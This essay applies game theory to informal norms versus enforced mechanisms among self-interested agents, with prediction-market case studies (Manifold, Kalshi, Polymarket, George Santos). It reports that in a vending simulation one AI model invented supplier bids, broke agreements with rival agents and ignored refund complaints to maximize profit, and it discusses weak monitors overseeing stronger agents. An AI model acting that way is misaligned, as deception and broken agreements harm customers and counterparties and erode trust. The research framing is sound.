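# When informal norms can replace incentive-compatible mechanisms among AI agents

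## The problem: agents that profit from outcomes they control

Self-interested agents can often influence the outcomes they profit from. A trader may judge the outcome of a market in which it holds a position, and a fishing crew decides how much to take from a lake that others also fish. Economists' standard remedy is an incentive-compatible mechanism, a set of enforced rules that makes honest or cooperative conduct each participant's most profitable choice. Where no such mechanism exists, communities have often relied on informal norms, which are shared expectations about conduct that the participants themselves uphold through approval, blame or exclusion. Economists and political scientists have long studied when such norms hold among people, and researchers have asked the same about AI systems since language models began to trade, bargain and delegate work to one another.

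In early 2026, one of these systems, an agent called Terminator2, opened a question titled *Will an AI agent run a profitable (>10% ROI) prediction market portfolio* on Manifold, a website where users bet an in-house currency, mana, on questions that other users write. Traders could bet on whether any AI agent would show a verified return above 10% by the end of the year while making its own decisions across at least ten markets. Terminator2 was running such a portfolio itself. It bought YES, told other traders that it had "skin in the game", and announced that it would settle the question based on whatever evidence people presented.

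Outcome control is an agent's power to decide or influence the event on which its own reward depends. Terminator2 could both rule on the evidence and supply it by trading well. Accrue's *Manifold Creator* lists the same account's markets, including some that the agent could settle by its own conduct, such as whether anyone would trick it into sending them exactly 1,000 mana. Humans with more at stake are in a similar position. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports a Wall Street Journal finding that some voters who settle disputes on the betting site Polymarket held positions in the disputed markets.

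### Terms

The technical sense of "mechanism" goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) describes a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives an example with a hidden action, in which a mine owner cannot see whether a worker digs hard. The worker shirks on a fixed wage. A $100 bonus, paid only if gold is found, makes hard work the worker's better choice and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

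An informal norm needs no payoff rule of this kind. Manifold's users uphold one if they think badly of creators who bet on their own questions and avoid those creators' markets. A declared norm is one that someone has stated to the participants, with or without penalties behind it, such as a line on the website asking creators not to bet. An honor code is a declared norm that participants pledge to keep and that others largely trust them to keep unwatched, as when students sign a pledge and then sit an exam without a proctor. A sanction is a penalty that others impose on a norm-breaker, from a scathing comment to a fine or removal from the site. Reputation is what others know or believe about an agent's past conduct and use to decide how to treat it, such as the ratings a buyer reads before paying a stranger.

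In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, either whatever the others do or because it expects them to defect, yet all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the usual example, two agents earn 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 2 and the other gets −1. Norms can solve such dilemmas, but enforcing them takes effort, so an agent may follow a norm and leave others to enforce it. This is called second-order free riding, and an example is a villager who never overfishes but never confronts a neighbor who does.

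### Why a formal mechanism may be missing

A mechanism needs outcomes that someone can specify in advance. Even for its seemingly simple question, Terminator2 soon had to clarify that the 10% meant trading profit on invested capital, which traders would have to separate from loans, bonuses and withdrawals, and that a human directing trades through a bot did not count. Open-ended tasks are harder to specify. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't say what methods the agent may use or when it should ask for consent, and no contract could list every case.

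Checking the facts costs money even when the wording is clear. A trader suggested that another bot, Dagonet, already met the conditions of Terminator2's question. Terminator2 replied that Dagonet's accounts, which showed total deposits of minus 287,000 mana, were too tangled to reveal the true return, and that somebody would still have to prove that the bot, not its owner, chose the trades. Kolt argues that complete monitoring is rarely possible even between people, because a client often hires an agent for knowledge the client lacks. Monitoring is harder still when AI agents act at superhuman speed and scale, and AI monitors have the same weaknesses as the agents they watch. Rauba and colleagues point out that when one language model delegates to others, it has no automatic access to the text its sub-agents have read, and often no access to the reasoning behind their answers.

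Somebody must also be able to collect the fines. Rauba and colleagues divide a mechanism into a decision rule, which limits what can happen, and a transfer rule, which assigns payments and penalties. A transfer rule requires someone who can make unwilling participants pay. Agents that belong to different owners, on a platform that anyone may leave, often have no one with that power over them.

The designer may also not know what the participants want. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study AI agents whose preferences and abilities are both unknown, assuming that an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one. In their model of testing before deployment, the designer can do as well as if it knew each model's preferences and abilities, provided the more capable models are less biased. If the more capable models are more biased, the designer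 gains nothing by asking models about themselves and does best to offer every model the same set of permitted actions.

A designer can sometimes succeed without knowing the agents' objectives. Bergemann and colleagues construct a menu of reward schedules from which a weak, biased monitor chooses one for a stronger agent. The monitor's best choice leads the stronger agent to take the action the human wants, and the human needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. But such constructions assume that the designer can set the agents' rewards at will, and a companion result, in which agents report on each other, also assumes that the designer can offer unlimited rewards without sacrificing anything. A developer training models comes close to that position, but a platform dealing with other people's finished agents does not. As Kolt notes, the platform cannot even assume that those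 agents care about money. Making them care about it would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve.

Formal mechanisms also have limits that enforcement cannot remove. In the Academy's example, Erika owns a piano, Peter may want to buy it, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. If both are free to walk away, no mechanism can produce a sale exactly when Peter values the piano more than Erika does. If both valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best possible mechanism produces a sale only when Peter's valuation exceeds Erika's by at least 0.25. It is therefore unfair to fault a norm merely for falling short of the ideal, since the best possible mechanism may too.

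### When cheating does not pay

Without outside enforcement, whatever makes cheating unprofitable has to come from how the other participants behave afterwards. Let g be the one-time gain from cheating, p the chance that others catch the cheat, and v the value per round of good standing, meaning the extra profit an agent earns because others are willing to deal with it. The discount factor δ is a number between 0 and 1 for how much the next round counts against this one; it can also be the chance that there is a next round. Suppose that an agent whom the others catch loses its standing for good, starting with the next round. It then loses δv in that round, δ²v in the one after, and so on:

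δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1−δ)

The agent suffers this loss with probability p, so cheating does not pay when

g ≤ p·δ·v/(1−δ)

The same limit applies to an agent that plans to cheat in every round until someone catches it.

With δ = 0.9 and v = 5, future good standing is worth 0.9 × 5 / 0.1 = 45. If others catch half of all cheats (p = 0.5), the norm holds against any temptation up to 22.5. If they catch one in ten (p = 0.1), the limit drops to 4.5, less than one round of good standing is worth. A longer future can make up for poor detection. With δ = 0.99 and p still at 0.1, the limit rises to 49.5.

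The economist Thomas Schelling stated the idea in 1956, before game theorists had the tools to prove it. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) quotes his argument that agreements hold because of future opportunities "whose value outweighs the momentary gain from cheating". Schelling added that parties with no shared future can create one by dividing a large deal into a series of small ones, which also lowers g at each step. The Academy gives the example of the black hamlet, a reef fish that carries both eggs and sperm. Partners lay their eggs in batches and take turns fertilizing them, so neither gains much by leaving early.

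The condition assumes that identities last, since an agent that can return under a new name loses nothing by abandoning its old one. It also assumes that no agent knows in advance which round will be the last. If agents knew, they would all cheat in that round because they would have no reputation left to protect. Expecting this, they would have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

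Even occasional disagreement about what counts as cheating can lower the limit sharply. Suppose that in each round the others mistake an honest agent for a cheater with probability q and condemn it. Good standing is then worth less, because an honest agent may lose it anyway, and honesty does less to protect it. The limit becomes (p−q)·δ·v/(1−δ(1−q)). With p = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and v = 5 as before, a false-alarm rate of one in ten cuts the limit from 22.5 to about 9.5.

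The last assumption is that others are willing to punish. Refusing to deal with a cheat means giving up a deal that might have been profitable, and each agent would prefer that someone else do it. If half of all cheats are detected but other agents punish only one in five of those, the effective p is 0.1, and the limit is back at 4.5.

### Why everyone may cheat anyway

Agents may still break the norm when the condition is met, because v depends on what the other agents do. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the gain from cheating a cooperative partner is 1, mutual cooperation is worth 1 more per round than mutual cheating, and each player sees what the other did, so p = 1. The condition therefore holds whenever δ is at least one half. But suppose each player expects the other to cheat in every round, whatever happens. A player who cooperates then earns −1 instead of the 0 from cheating and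 gains nothing later, so the best reply is to cheat in every round too. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best reply to the others, and here mutual cheating and lasting cooperation are both Nash equilibria.

The folk theorem is a general result that circulated among game theorists in the 1950s before anyone published it. It shows that if players care enough about the future, repeated play can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* (2005), Robert Aumann carried out the first full formal analysis of infinitely repeated games. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for language models that each guide many players. If one model's players stray too far from the prescribed frequencies of actions,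 the other models hold down that model's payoff for a fixed number of periods and then return to cooperation. The theorem shows that such strategies exist, but it doesn't predict which of the many possible outcomes a population will reach.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) defines a norm as a regularity of behavior that members maintain by affecting one another's interests, and that could have turned out differently. Its examples include sharecropping contracts in more than 300 Indian villages. Nearly everyone within a village divided the harvest on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall. The paper also cites an experiment in which pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish undercutting with temporary price wars. Over 1,000 runs with identical settings, the algorithms settled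 on different prices. High-frequency traders, by contrast, cannot punish a rival for being fast, and their race for speed has only one outcome. On this account, sanctions can turn a dilemma with one bad outcome into a choice among several stable ones. However, an arrangement that is stable among the agents may harm their customers, as in the pricing experiment.

A group that could sustain a norm therefore still has to settle on it. Schelling found that people can often do this without talking by choosing the option that stands out. For example, when two people will win a prize if they name the same positive whole number, most choose 1. A declared norm can stand out in the same way. Once a platform announces that creators must not bet on their own questions, each agent knows what the others have read and can expect them to shun a creator who bets. If g is above the limit, though, the announcement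 alone does not make cheating less profitable.

Formal mechanisms can also have bad equilibria. Ordinary double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both submit bids, have some equilibria with hardly any trade. Eric Maskin worked out how a designer can rule out bad equilibria in advance, but an informal norm usually has no designer to do this.

### What self-interest means for a language model

A language-model agent is an AI system built on a large language model that chooses actions in an environment. Here, an agent is self-interested if somebody has instructed or trained it to maximize its own payoff. The instruction can be a single sentence. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a simulation in which each model was told to maximize its bank balance after one simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* confirms that the only headline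 score in the current version of this test is the money at the end of the year. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached a record average of $11,182 in a competitive run. In that run, it invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Under that scoring, breaking an agreement lowers an agent's score only if the agent loses business as a result.

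It is harder to tell what training instills. Bergemann and colleagues allow three interpretations of an AI system's "preferences": whatever training has reinforced, a shorthand for stable, consistent choices, or a benchmark that agents competing in markets should come to resemble. They add that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, so a model that pursues profit in the vending simulation may behave differently under other instructions.

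Anagnou and Salge distinguish stakes given in a prompt from stakes a model inherits through training. Their evidence for inherited stakes includes experiments in which models abandoned a correct answer after reading that several other participants had given the same wrong one, even though there was no reward for agreeing. In another study, models deferred to their peers more often when their votes carried their names or would count in a performance review.

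An agent may keep a norm by calculation or by disposition. A calculating agent compares g with the limit each time and cheats as soon as p is low enough. A disposition to keep the norm works like an extra penalty for cheating, c, that applies whether or not the cheating is detected. The condition then becomes g ≤ c + p·δ·v/(1−δ). With c = 10 and p = 0.1, the earlier limit of 4.5 rises to 14.5, and it is still 10 when nobody is watching (p = 0). An honor code depends on c being large, but nobody knows in advance how large c is for a language model, and instructing the model to maximize a bank balance may well reduce it.

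Anagnou and Salge propose removing the agents' means of rewarding and punishing one another to see whether a regularity in their behavior survives. If it disappears, active enforcement was sustaining it. If it survives, the agents may have absorbed a norm that their group once enforced, or they may be repeating a habit from their training data that the group never enforced. The test has to measure what agents do, because a language model may apologize for a breach, promise to change, and then repeat it.

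## Prediction markets whose traders decide the result

A prediction market sells contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If a YES share pays $1 and trades at 70 cents, traders collectively treat the event as roughly 70% likely. Before anyone gets paid, somebody has to declare what happened, which is called resolution. Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, argue that the forecast in the price is the only thing of value such a market produces, since traders' gains come entirely from other traders' losses. The forecast loses much of its value if traders can win by choosing the result.

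Traders have found several ways to decide the results they bet on. On Manifold, the person who opens a market also judges it. On Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet real money, a politician bet on whether he would attend a speech. On Polymarket, some traders appear to have moved the Bitcoin price that settled their bets.

### Manifold's design

Anyone can open a Manifold market on nearly any question, trade in it with mana, and decide how it resolves. The creator can choose YES, NO, N/A (which cancels the market) or a percentage. A market that resolves at 75% pays 0.75 mana per YES share. When the founders launched the site in early 2022, they acknowledged that a creator could judge dishonestly and leave traders without recourse. They accepted the risk because a single judge can settle questions that no official source covers, such as whether someone will enjoy living in a new city.

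Manifold's *Community FAQ*, which the user Isaac King compiled around June 2022, says "nothing" happens if a creator resolves a market incorrectly. The site did not enforce resolutions, and the FAQ advised users to avoid the markets of creators they distrusted. Creators could bet on their own questions. Betting "normally" was fine, but a creator who put everything on the correct answer just before closing might find that fewer people joined their next market. The FAQ encouraged trading on private information because it makes prices more accurate, except when a trader colluded with a creator, which would probably give both a bad reputation.

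Users could check a creator's reputation by looking up past resolutions on the creator's profile, reading the comments on old markets or asking in the site's chat group. Trades had been anonymous by default, but from June 1, 2022, every trade appeared on the trader's profile, so anyone could see whether a creator had bought YES before ruling YES. In one early case, a user opened a market on whether another creator would correctly resolve a question about Donald Trump. Newcomers can treat a low price in such a market as a warning, although the second market also needs an honest judge.

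Under later guidance, in force in January 2026, Manifold expects creators to clarify vague criteria and not to exploit loopholes in their own markets. If only the creator or close friends can answer a question, such as whether the creator will eat pizza tonight, moderators may make the market unranked, so that it does not count toward the site's competitive leagues. Such a market stays ranked only if the creator does not trade, gives friends no advantage and says at the outset what concrete evidence will settle it. Moderators may also cancel a vague market that its creator has abandoned, and they can overturn some results. Traders can now rate creators. The FAQ's "Nothing" is therefore out of date, but the guidance sets no fine for a false resolution, and Manifold still relies mainly on reputation to deter one.

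Some creators publish their own rules for the markets they run. In a list updated in August 2024, one frequent creator promises to fix any conflict between a question's title and its description as soon as someone points it out. Anyone who bets on the ambiguity before then does so at their own risk. The creator also says they will resolve a market early, generally once it trades above 95% or below 5% and the remaining doubt is no longer interesting. Such rules cannot force a creator to be honest, but they make dishonest rulings easier to recognize and traders less likely to condemn an honest creator over a misunderstanding.

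### When a false resolution pays

Suppose a creator holds 100 YES shares and the true answer is NO. The shares pay 100 mana if the creator falsely resolves the market to YES and nothing if the creator resolves it honestly, so the gain from cheating, g, is 100. The purchase price doesn't affect g because the creator has already spent it.

Under the January 2026 guidance, a creator receives a bonus of 5 mana for each of the first 50 people who trade in a market, so a market with 10 traders earns 50 mana. If that is typical, the creator opens one market per round, and traders would abandon a known cheat entirely, then good standing is worth v = 50 per round. With a discount factor of 0.9, future good standing is worth 0.9 × 50 / 0.1 = 450 mana. Under the basic condition, the creator stays honest if the gain from cheating is less than this value times the chance of detection. If traders catch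 half of all false resolutions, the limit is 225 mana, so a creator who could gain 100 by cheating does better by being honest. On a private question where traders catch one in ten, the limit is 45 and the same creator does better by cheating. The creator breaks even when the chance of detection is 100/450, or about 22%.

Capping creators' positions in their own markets limits what they can gain from a false resolution. With a cap of 45 shares, the gain is at most 45 mana, and honesty is the better choice even on the private question. The right cap depends on how long the creator expects to stay. For a creator who is likely to leave soon, with a discount factor of 0.5, the cap on the private question can be at most 5 shares. Manifold's condition for ranking such questions is in effect a cap of zero.

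Caps also have to apply to people, not accounts. A creator with 45 shares in one account and 100 in another gains 145 from a lie, so how well a cap works depends on how reliably the site can link accounts to their owners. Even an effective cap can make the price less informative, because the creator often knows more about the question than anyone else and can trade less on that knowledge.

The option to resolve at a percentage makes small lies attractive. Suppose our creator resolves at 40% when the truth is NO. The creator gains 40 mana, and traders may accept the result as an honest reading of a close case. If the chance of detection therefore falls from one in two to one in twenty, the limit falls from 225 to 22.5. The 40 mana is above that limit, so the creator would gain by shading the result, though not by reversing it.

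### Can traders trust creators with a stake?

Manifold's founders expected reputation to solve most of the problem. They thought a market would become large only if its creator had a record of judging fairly, and that newcomers could build such a record by first resolving questions that were easy to check. They expected personal questions to attract few traders, so there would be little to steal. They also observed that most creators cared more about getting an answer than about earning fees.

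Critics pointed out that nobody can verify the answer to a private question, such as whether a person enjoyed a trip. Traders would have to see many suspicious rulings before they could be confident that a creator was cheating, and the creator could meanwhile collect the profits through other accounts. A defender of the system replied that people already judge ambiguous questions with bias, for example along party lines, and that a little more bias from profit might not matter. But traders can anticipate political bias if they know the judge's politics, whereas they can't tell which way a creator is biased if the creator bets through a hidden account.

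These arguments date from the site's first months, and neither side had a count of false resolutions. Individual disputes do not settle the question either. Terminator2, for example, held YES shares when it declined to accept that the bot Dagonet had already met its conditions. A creator with a stake can evidently rule against its own interest, at least when everyone is watching and the amounts are small.

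### Checking a random few

A platform could hire an independent checker to judge results instead of leaving this to creators, but most markets are too small to justify the fee. Checking a few markets at random is cheaper. After trading closes, the platform pays the checker with probability r and settles the market according to the checker's finding. Otherwise, it cancels the market and refunds everyone.

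Consider a trader who buys n shares at price x and believes that the chance of YES is q. The expected profit is

r·n·(q − x)

This is positive whenever q is greater than x, however small r is, so the trader still wants to buy when the price is too low and sell when it is too high. The creator can trade too, since creators no longer decide anything. The method is incentive-compatible as long as the checker is honest and nobody can predict or rig the lottery.

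However, rewards shrink along with r. If a check costs 500 mana and the platform checks one market in twenty, the average cost per market falls to 25 mana. But a trader who buys 100 shares at 0.50 and puts the true chance at 60% now expects a profit of 0.5 mana instead of 10. If researching the question takes effort worth 2 mana, the trader won't do it. To restore the expected profit, the trader would need 2,000 shares, which ties up 1,000 mana instead of 50 and risks losing all of it. Buying that many shares would also push up the price.

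Alternatively, the platform could let creators judge every market, audit a random few and fine the cheats. If an audit also corrects the result, a lie gains g with probability 1 − r and costs the fine F with probability r. Cheating does not pay when

r·F ≥ (1 − r)·g

For g = 100 and r = 1/20, the fine must be at least 1,900 mana, which equals the trader bonuses from 38 typical markets. Traders keep their full rewards because every market settles. However, the platform would have to collect a deposit in advance, since a creator who faces such a fine can abandon the account.

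Neither method helps when a trader controls the event itself. If a politician skipped a speech to win a bet, a checker would still correctly report that the politician missed it.

### Traders who vote on the outcome

Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, model that problem with two players, Alice and Bob. Each receives a private signal, 0 or 1, about the quality of something. Alice trades first, in a market that opens at a price of 0.5. Bob may trade next, but with some probability he doesn't show up to the market. Both then vote 0 or 1, and the contract pays the average of the two votes. The model assumes that anyone who has traded votes to maximize their profit, and that Bob votes honestly if he hasn't traded.

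Both players trade with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and pays traders for moving it closer to the final result. In one version, a trader earns the reduction in the squared distance between the price and the result. Suppose Alice raises the price to P, which commits her to voting 1. Bob can also vote 1 and move the price to 1, which earns him (1 − P)². Or he can vote 0, which makes the result 0.5, and move the price down to 0.5, which earns him (P − 0.5)². The two options earn him the same amount at P = 0.75, and above that price he earns more by voting against Alice.

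So if Alice expects Bob to trade, she stops at 0.75 and leaves him just enough profit to join her. Bob raises the price to 1, both vote 1, and Alice earns 0.1875 while Bob earns 0.0625. Bob's vote doesn't depend on his signal. The final price predicts the result perfectly only because the traders have fixed it, so the result no longer reflects what they know about quality.

The price can be an honest forecast if Bob is very unlikely to trade. Suppose Alice believes there is a 75% chance that his signal is 1. If he is certain to stay out, she expects an average vote of 0.875 and sets the price there. With the same belief, she switches to the collusive price of 0.75 once the chance that Bob trades exceeds about 5%. At that price, an observer learns only which signal Alice thinks Bob is more likely to have.

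Chakraborty and Das did not intend the model for large elections, where each voter has almost no influence. Alice and Bob also have no future dealings in the model, so neither has a reputation to lose. Within those limits, the model supports a norm that judges should not trade at all, because even a small chance that one of them will trade can spoil the forecast.

### Moving the price that settles the bet

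Traders can also control a result that looks objective. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that paid $1 if Bitcoin was at or above its opening price five minutes later. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) shows how a trader can profit from such a contract by buying or selling Bitcoin just before settlement.

The model has one market for an asset and another for a contract that pays if the asset's closing price, plus a little random noise, is above a set level. The asset's true value is either high or low with equal probability. Some traders in the asset know the value, and others buy or sell at random. The manipulator has no information about the value. She buys the contract, watches one ordinary trade in the asset and then decides whether to buy the asset just before the close. Dealers in both markets see every order but not who sent it.

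If the ordinary trade was a sale, the manipulator is likely to lose the contract unless she buys the asset late. The dealer thinks her purchase might come from someone who knows that the value is high, so he raises the price toward the level at which the contract pays. She overpays for the asset but may win the contract. Dai and colleagues assume that the noise is small compared with the effect of one order, and that winning the contract is worth the cost of moving the price.

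The manipulator does better if she manipulates only some of the time. The more often dealers expect a manipulator, the less they raise the price after a late purchase. The model assumes that dealers know how often she enters the market, because the same contract reopens hundreds of times a day and they can learn the pattern. They can't tell her from other contract buyers, so after anyone buys the contract, the asset dealer raises the price less in response to late purchases, which tilts the closing price against the contract buyer. The manipulator can offset this by pushing the price, but an ordinary buyer can't. The ordinary buyer's loss goes partly to the manipulator and partly to the dealer who sold the contract. The asset's price also becomes less informative, even though dealers become more willing to trade because they have less reason to fear informed traders.

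The evidence from Polymarket fits the model well. After the launch, net order flow in the final ten seconds of each five-minute period rose by about 50% on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The increase was about 3.9 times as large when the contract was nearly even, when pushing the price is most likely to decide the result. In those cases, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a reaction to real news should have lasted.

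Dai and colleagues then examined the 10% of periods with the most unusual late order flow, about 1,600 periods. In ordinary periods, a side the market rated at 90% or more just before the close lost 1% of the time. Such a side lost 34% of the time when a late push ran against it. Hedging by dealers is an unlikely explanation, because a dealer has almost nothing to hedge once a contract is nearly decided.

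Of about 243,000 accounts, 821 together made $8.2 million in the suspect periods and broke even the rest of the time, while ordinary retail traders lost $7.6 million in the suspect periods. Dai and colleagues identified these 821 accounts by their profits, not by direct evidence of intent, so some may belong to traders who were just lucky.

A longer contract or an averaged settlement price could make a final push less effective. Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract used the same settlement rule, but late order flow rose by only about 7% and the price did not reverse afterwards. Over a longer period, ordinary trading usually moves the price too far for a final push to matter. In August 2026, weeks after Bloomberg reported the study's first version, Polymarket began settling its contracts on an average price. Since August 14, the average has covered the last 60 seconds, so a ten-second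 push moves the settlement price only a sixth as much.

The manipulation largely disappeared. The 921 accounts that Dai and colleagues had identified as suspect by the same method made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after. Some decline was to be expected, since any group of past winners includes some who were lucky. But the unusual order flow also largely vanished, which luck cannot explain. Polymarket largely stopped the manipulation without a norm or a penalty, by making a push less profitable.

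### Real-money platforms adopt rules

An averaging rule works for prices but not for a contract on whether one person will attend an event, so for contracts like this the platforms restrict who can trade. Akin's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026) reproduces a Kalshi rule that bans anyone with influence over an event from trading on it, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". The ban applies even if the trader never uses that influence. On March 23, 2026, Polymarket also barred people in a position to influence an outcome from betting on it. The change covers both its small US exchange and the offshore site where most of its trading happens, according to Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026).

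JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance* reports that no US exchange had disciplined anyone for alleged manipulation of an event contract before February 25, 2026. Kalshi announced that day that it had fined a candidate for governor of California $2,246.36 for trading on his own candidacy and suspended him for five years. It later fined a Senate candidate in Virginia $6,229.30 for the same offense.

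In the best-documented case, former congressman George Santos traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address on February 24, 2026. In Akin's account, Santos began buying YES on February 12. Early on February 22, he asked his followers on X what kind of suit he should wear to the speech. The price of YES rose sharply within hours, and he sold at a profit. The next day, he posted a video insisting that he would attend, and about 40 minutes later he started buying NO. On the day of the speech, he wrote that he was watching from an airport. The price of NO rose, and he sold again. The Block's *Kalshi issues first permanent ban to former Rep. George Santos* (2026) reports that his lawyer said Santos had booked a flight and a hotel because he expected to go.

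Santos sold both positions instead of waiting for the contracts to pay out. His control over the event was valuable because other traders believed what he told them about his plans. Insider-trading law fit the case poorly because it applies when someone misuses information that belongs to another, and, as Akin explains, Santos's travel plans were his own. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of these exchanges, therefore charged him with manipulation, its first such case in a prediction market.

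He settled on July 31 without admitting or denying the findings. He gave up about $17,500 in profit, paid a penalty of the same size and accepted a three-year trading ban. If those were the only consequences, a trader who cared only about money would cheat whenever the chance of getting caught was below one half. On August 31, Kalshi added a fine of just over $71,000 and its first permanent ban. The payments total about $106,000, so the same scheme loses money on average if the chance of getting caught exceeds about one in six.

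The Block's *Former White House teleprompter operator ordered to pay $172,000 for Kalshi trades* (2026) reports that Kalshi's referrals to the CFTC led to both the Santos case and the operator's. The operator profited from knowing in advance what the president planned to say in speeches but, unlike Santos, was not betting on his own conduct.

### Refusing to list the contract

Macey and Enriques would prevent many such cases by having exchanges and the CFTC presume that corruption-prone contracts should not be listed. They define a corruption-prone contract as one whose payoff depends on events that a market participant can materially influence. They model this on life insurance law. Since 1774, English law has refused to recognize a policy on a stranger's life, even if the holder has done nothing to harm the stranger, because the holder would profit from the death.

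Macey and Enriques mainly argue that such manipulation is hard to detect. A baseball pitcher can decide whether his next pitch is a ball or a strike, and a deliberate ball looks like any other. Punishing him afterward requires someone to notice the pitch and prove why he threw it. Not listing the contract avoids the need for either. A bet on the winner of the game is much safer because dozens of players affect the result. Macey and Enriques add that little is lost by banning bets on single pitches or on what an executive will say, since such forecasts are hardly useful. They mention the chief executive of a large cryptocurrency exchange who, on an earnings call, read out the entire list of words on which people had bet.

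They would still let an exchange list a contract if independent verification, position limits or the exclusion of certain traders removed the danger. They would also permit bets on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, even though a small group controls those decisions, because businesses can use the bets to insure against rate changes. They suggest letting exchanges decide whether to list contracts that could cause no public harm. They place the Santos bet close to this category, since it harmed only the exchange's reputation and the people who bet against him.

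Macey and Enriques contrast their proposal with Turk, Holden and Haugh's, which would allow such contracts and punish manipulation aggressively afterwards. The Santos case gives some support to both sides. Kalshi and the CFTC caught him, but he had announced his plans publicly online between trades. Someone who bought NO and stayed home without telling anyone would have been much harder to catch.

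The CFTC has moved partway toward restricting listings. Its current rules ban five categories of contract outright. Its proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (June 2026), would judge contracts in the restricted categories by public-interest factors, including threats to market integrity. Cahill's *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that in sports, the proposal favors contracts on combined outcomes, such as a final score, over those that depend on one person's actions.

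### Why norms gave way to rules

Stakes are an obvious part of the explanation. At the 2022 exchange rate of 100 mana to the dollar, the creator in the example above gains about $1 by lying. Santos made about $17,500, and the 821 Polymarket accounts made roughly $10,000 each. Larger sums raise g, while a trader's reputation on the site may be worth no more. But Kalshi also imposed five-year suspensions in cases that led to fines of a few thousand dollars, so large sums are not the only reason platforms enforce formal rules.

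Anonymity also matters because it lets traders escape a bad reputation. Every Polymarket trade is on a public blockchain, which is how Dai and colleagues could trace the profits, but the public usually cannot see who owns an account. An owner with a bad reputation can therefore open a new one. On Manifold, a market creator who does this loses a visible record of past resolutions. Santos traded on an exchange that could identify him, which didn't deter him but did make it possible to fine and ban him. The CFTC is now extending the power to identify traders. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, reports that exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027.

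Traders are less able to punish one another on a large exchange than on a small platform. A Manifold trader sees the creator's name on the market and can stay away. On a large exchange, a trader buys from whoever offers the best price and can't avoid a particular seller. Even if every trader had despised Santos, they could not have refused to trade with him, so a good reputation among them did almost nothing for him as a trader. Only the exchange or the regulator could exclude him. The number of contracts also makes it harder for traders to watch one another. Macey and Enriques cite CFTC figures showing that exchanges listed about 220 event contracts in all of 2021 and more than 8,000 in May 2026 alone.

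Manifold differs from the real-money platforms in all three respects, so comparing them cannot show which matters most. Outside pressure also affected the timing of the March 2026 measures, which Venable's *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026) describes as an attempt to move closer to CFTC guidance and proposed legislation.

The Bitcoin contracts offer a cleaner comparison because the five-minute and fifteen-minute versions ran on the same platform, with real money and the same pseudonymous accounts. Traders manipulated the five-minute version on a large scale, but not the fifteen-minute version. Real money and anonymity were therefore not enough to produce widespread manipulation unless it was also cheap to change the result.

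## Rules that are only declared: honor codes and a written ban on collusion

Kalshi's ban on trading by people with influence over an event came with fines, and Polymarket changed how its Bitcoin contracts settle. Many rules have no fine or design change to enforce them. A college may ask students to sign a pledge and then leave the exam unsupervised, and a developer may write "do not collude" into a model's prompt. If nobody can detect a breach, an agent keeps the rule only if its reluctance to break it outweighs the gain. A declared norm then works only if it strengthens that reluctance or if the reluctance was already strong.

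### Honor codes at colleges

In 1964, William Bowers reported less cheating at US colleges with honor codes than at those without. Almost thirty years later, Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño surveyed 6,096 students at 31 colleges and found the same pattern, as they did again about five years after that. According to *Academic dishonesty* (2017), a reprint of their 1993 article, they chose colleges for the first survey by starting from 33 institutions that had taken part in a 1988 conference on honor systems at Princeton, and 14 colleges with honor codes agreed to participate.

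Such a sample cannot show that the codes reduced cheating. Suppose a code has no effect, but applicants who dislike cheating prefer colleges that have one. If 30% of students at code colleges cheat and 50% of students elsewhere do, a survey will find a 20-point gap that the code did not cause. The colleges are self-selected too. A college where few students cheat can more safely leave exams unsupervised, and one that sends people to a conference on honor systems probably takes its code more seriously than most. The surveys also rely on self-reports, and students who have signed a pledge may be more reluctant to admit breaking it.

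Even if the codes do reduce cheating, they come with a system of monitoring and discipline. According to *Faculty and academic integrity*, a survey of teachers at colleges with and without honor codes, those at code colleges are more willing to leave enforcement to that system, while teachers elsewhere are more likely to catch and deal with cheaters themselves. Honor-code students therefore still face a chance of punishment, though it may come from the system instead of their teachers.

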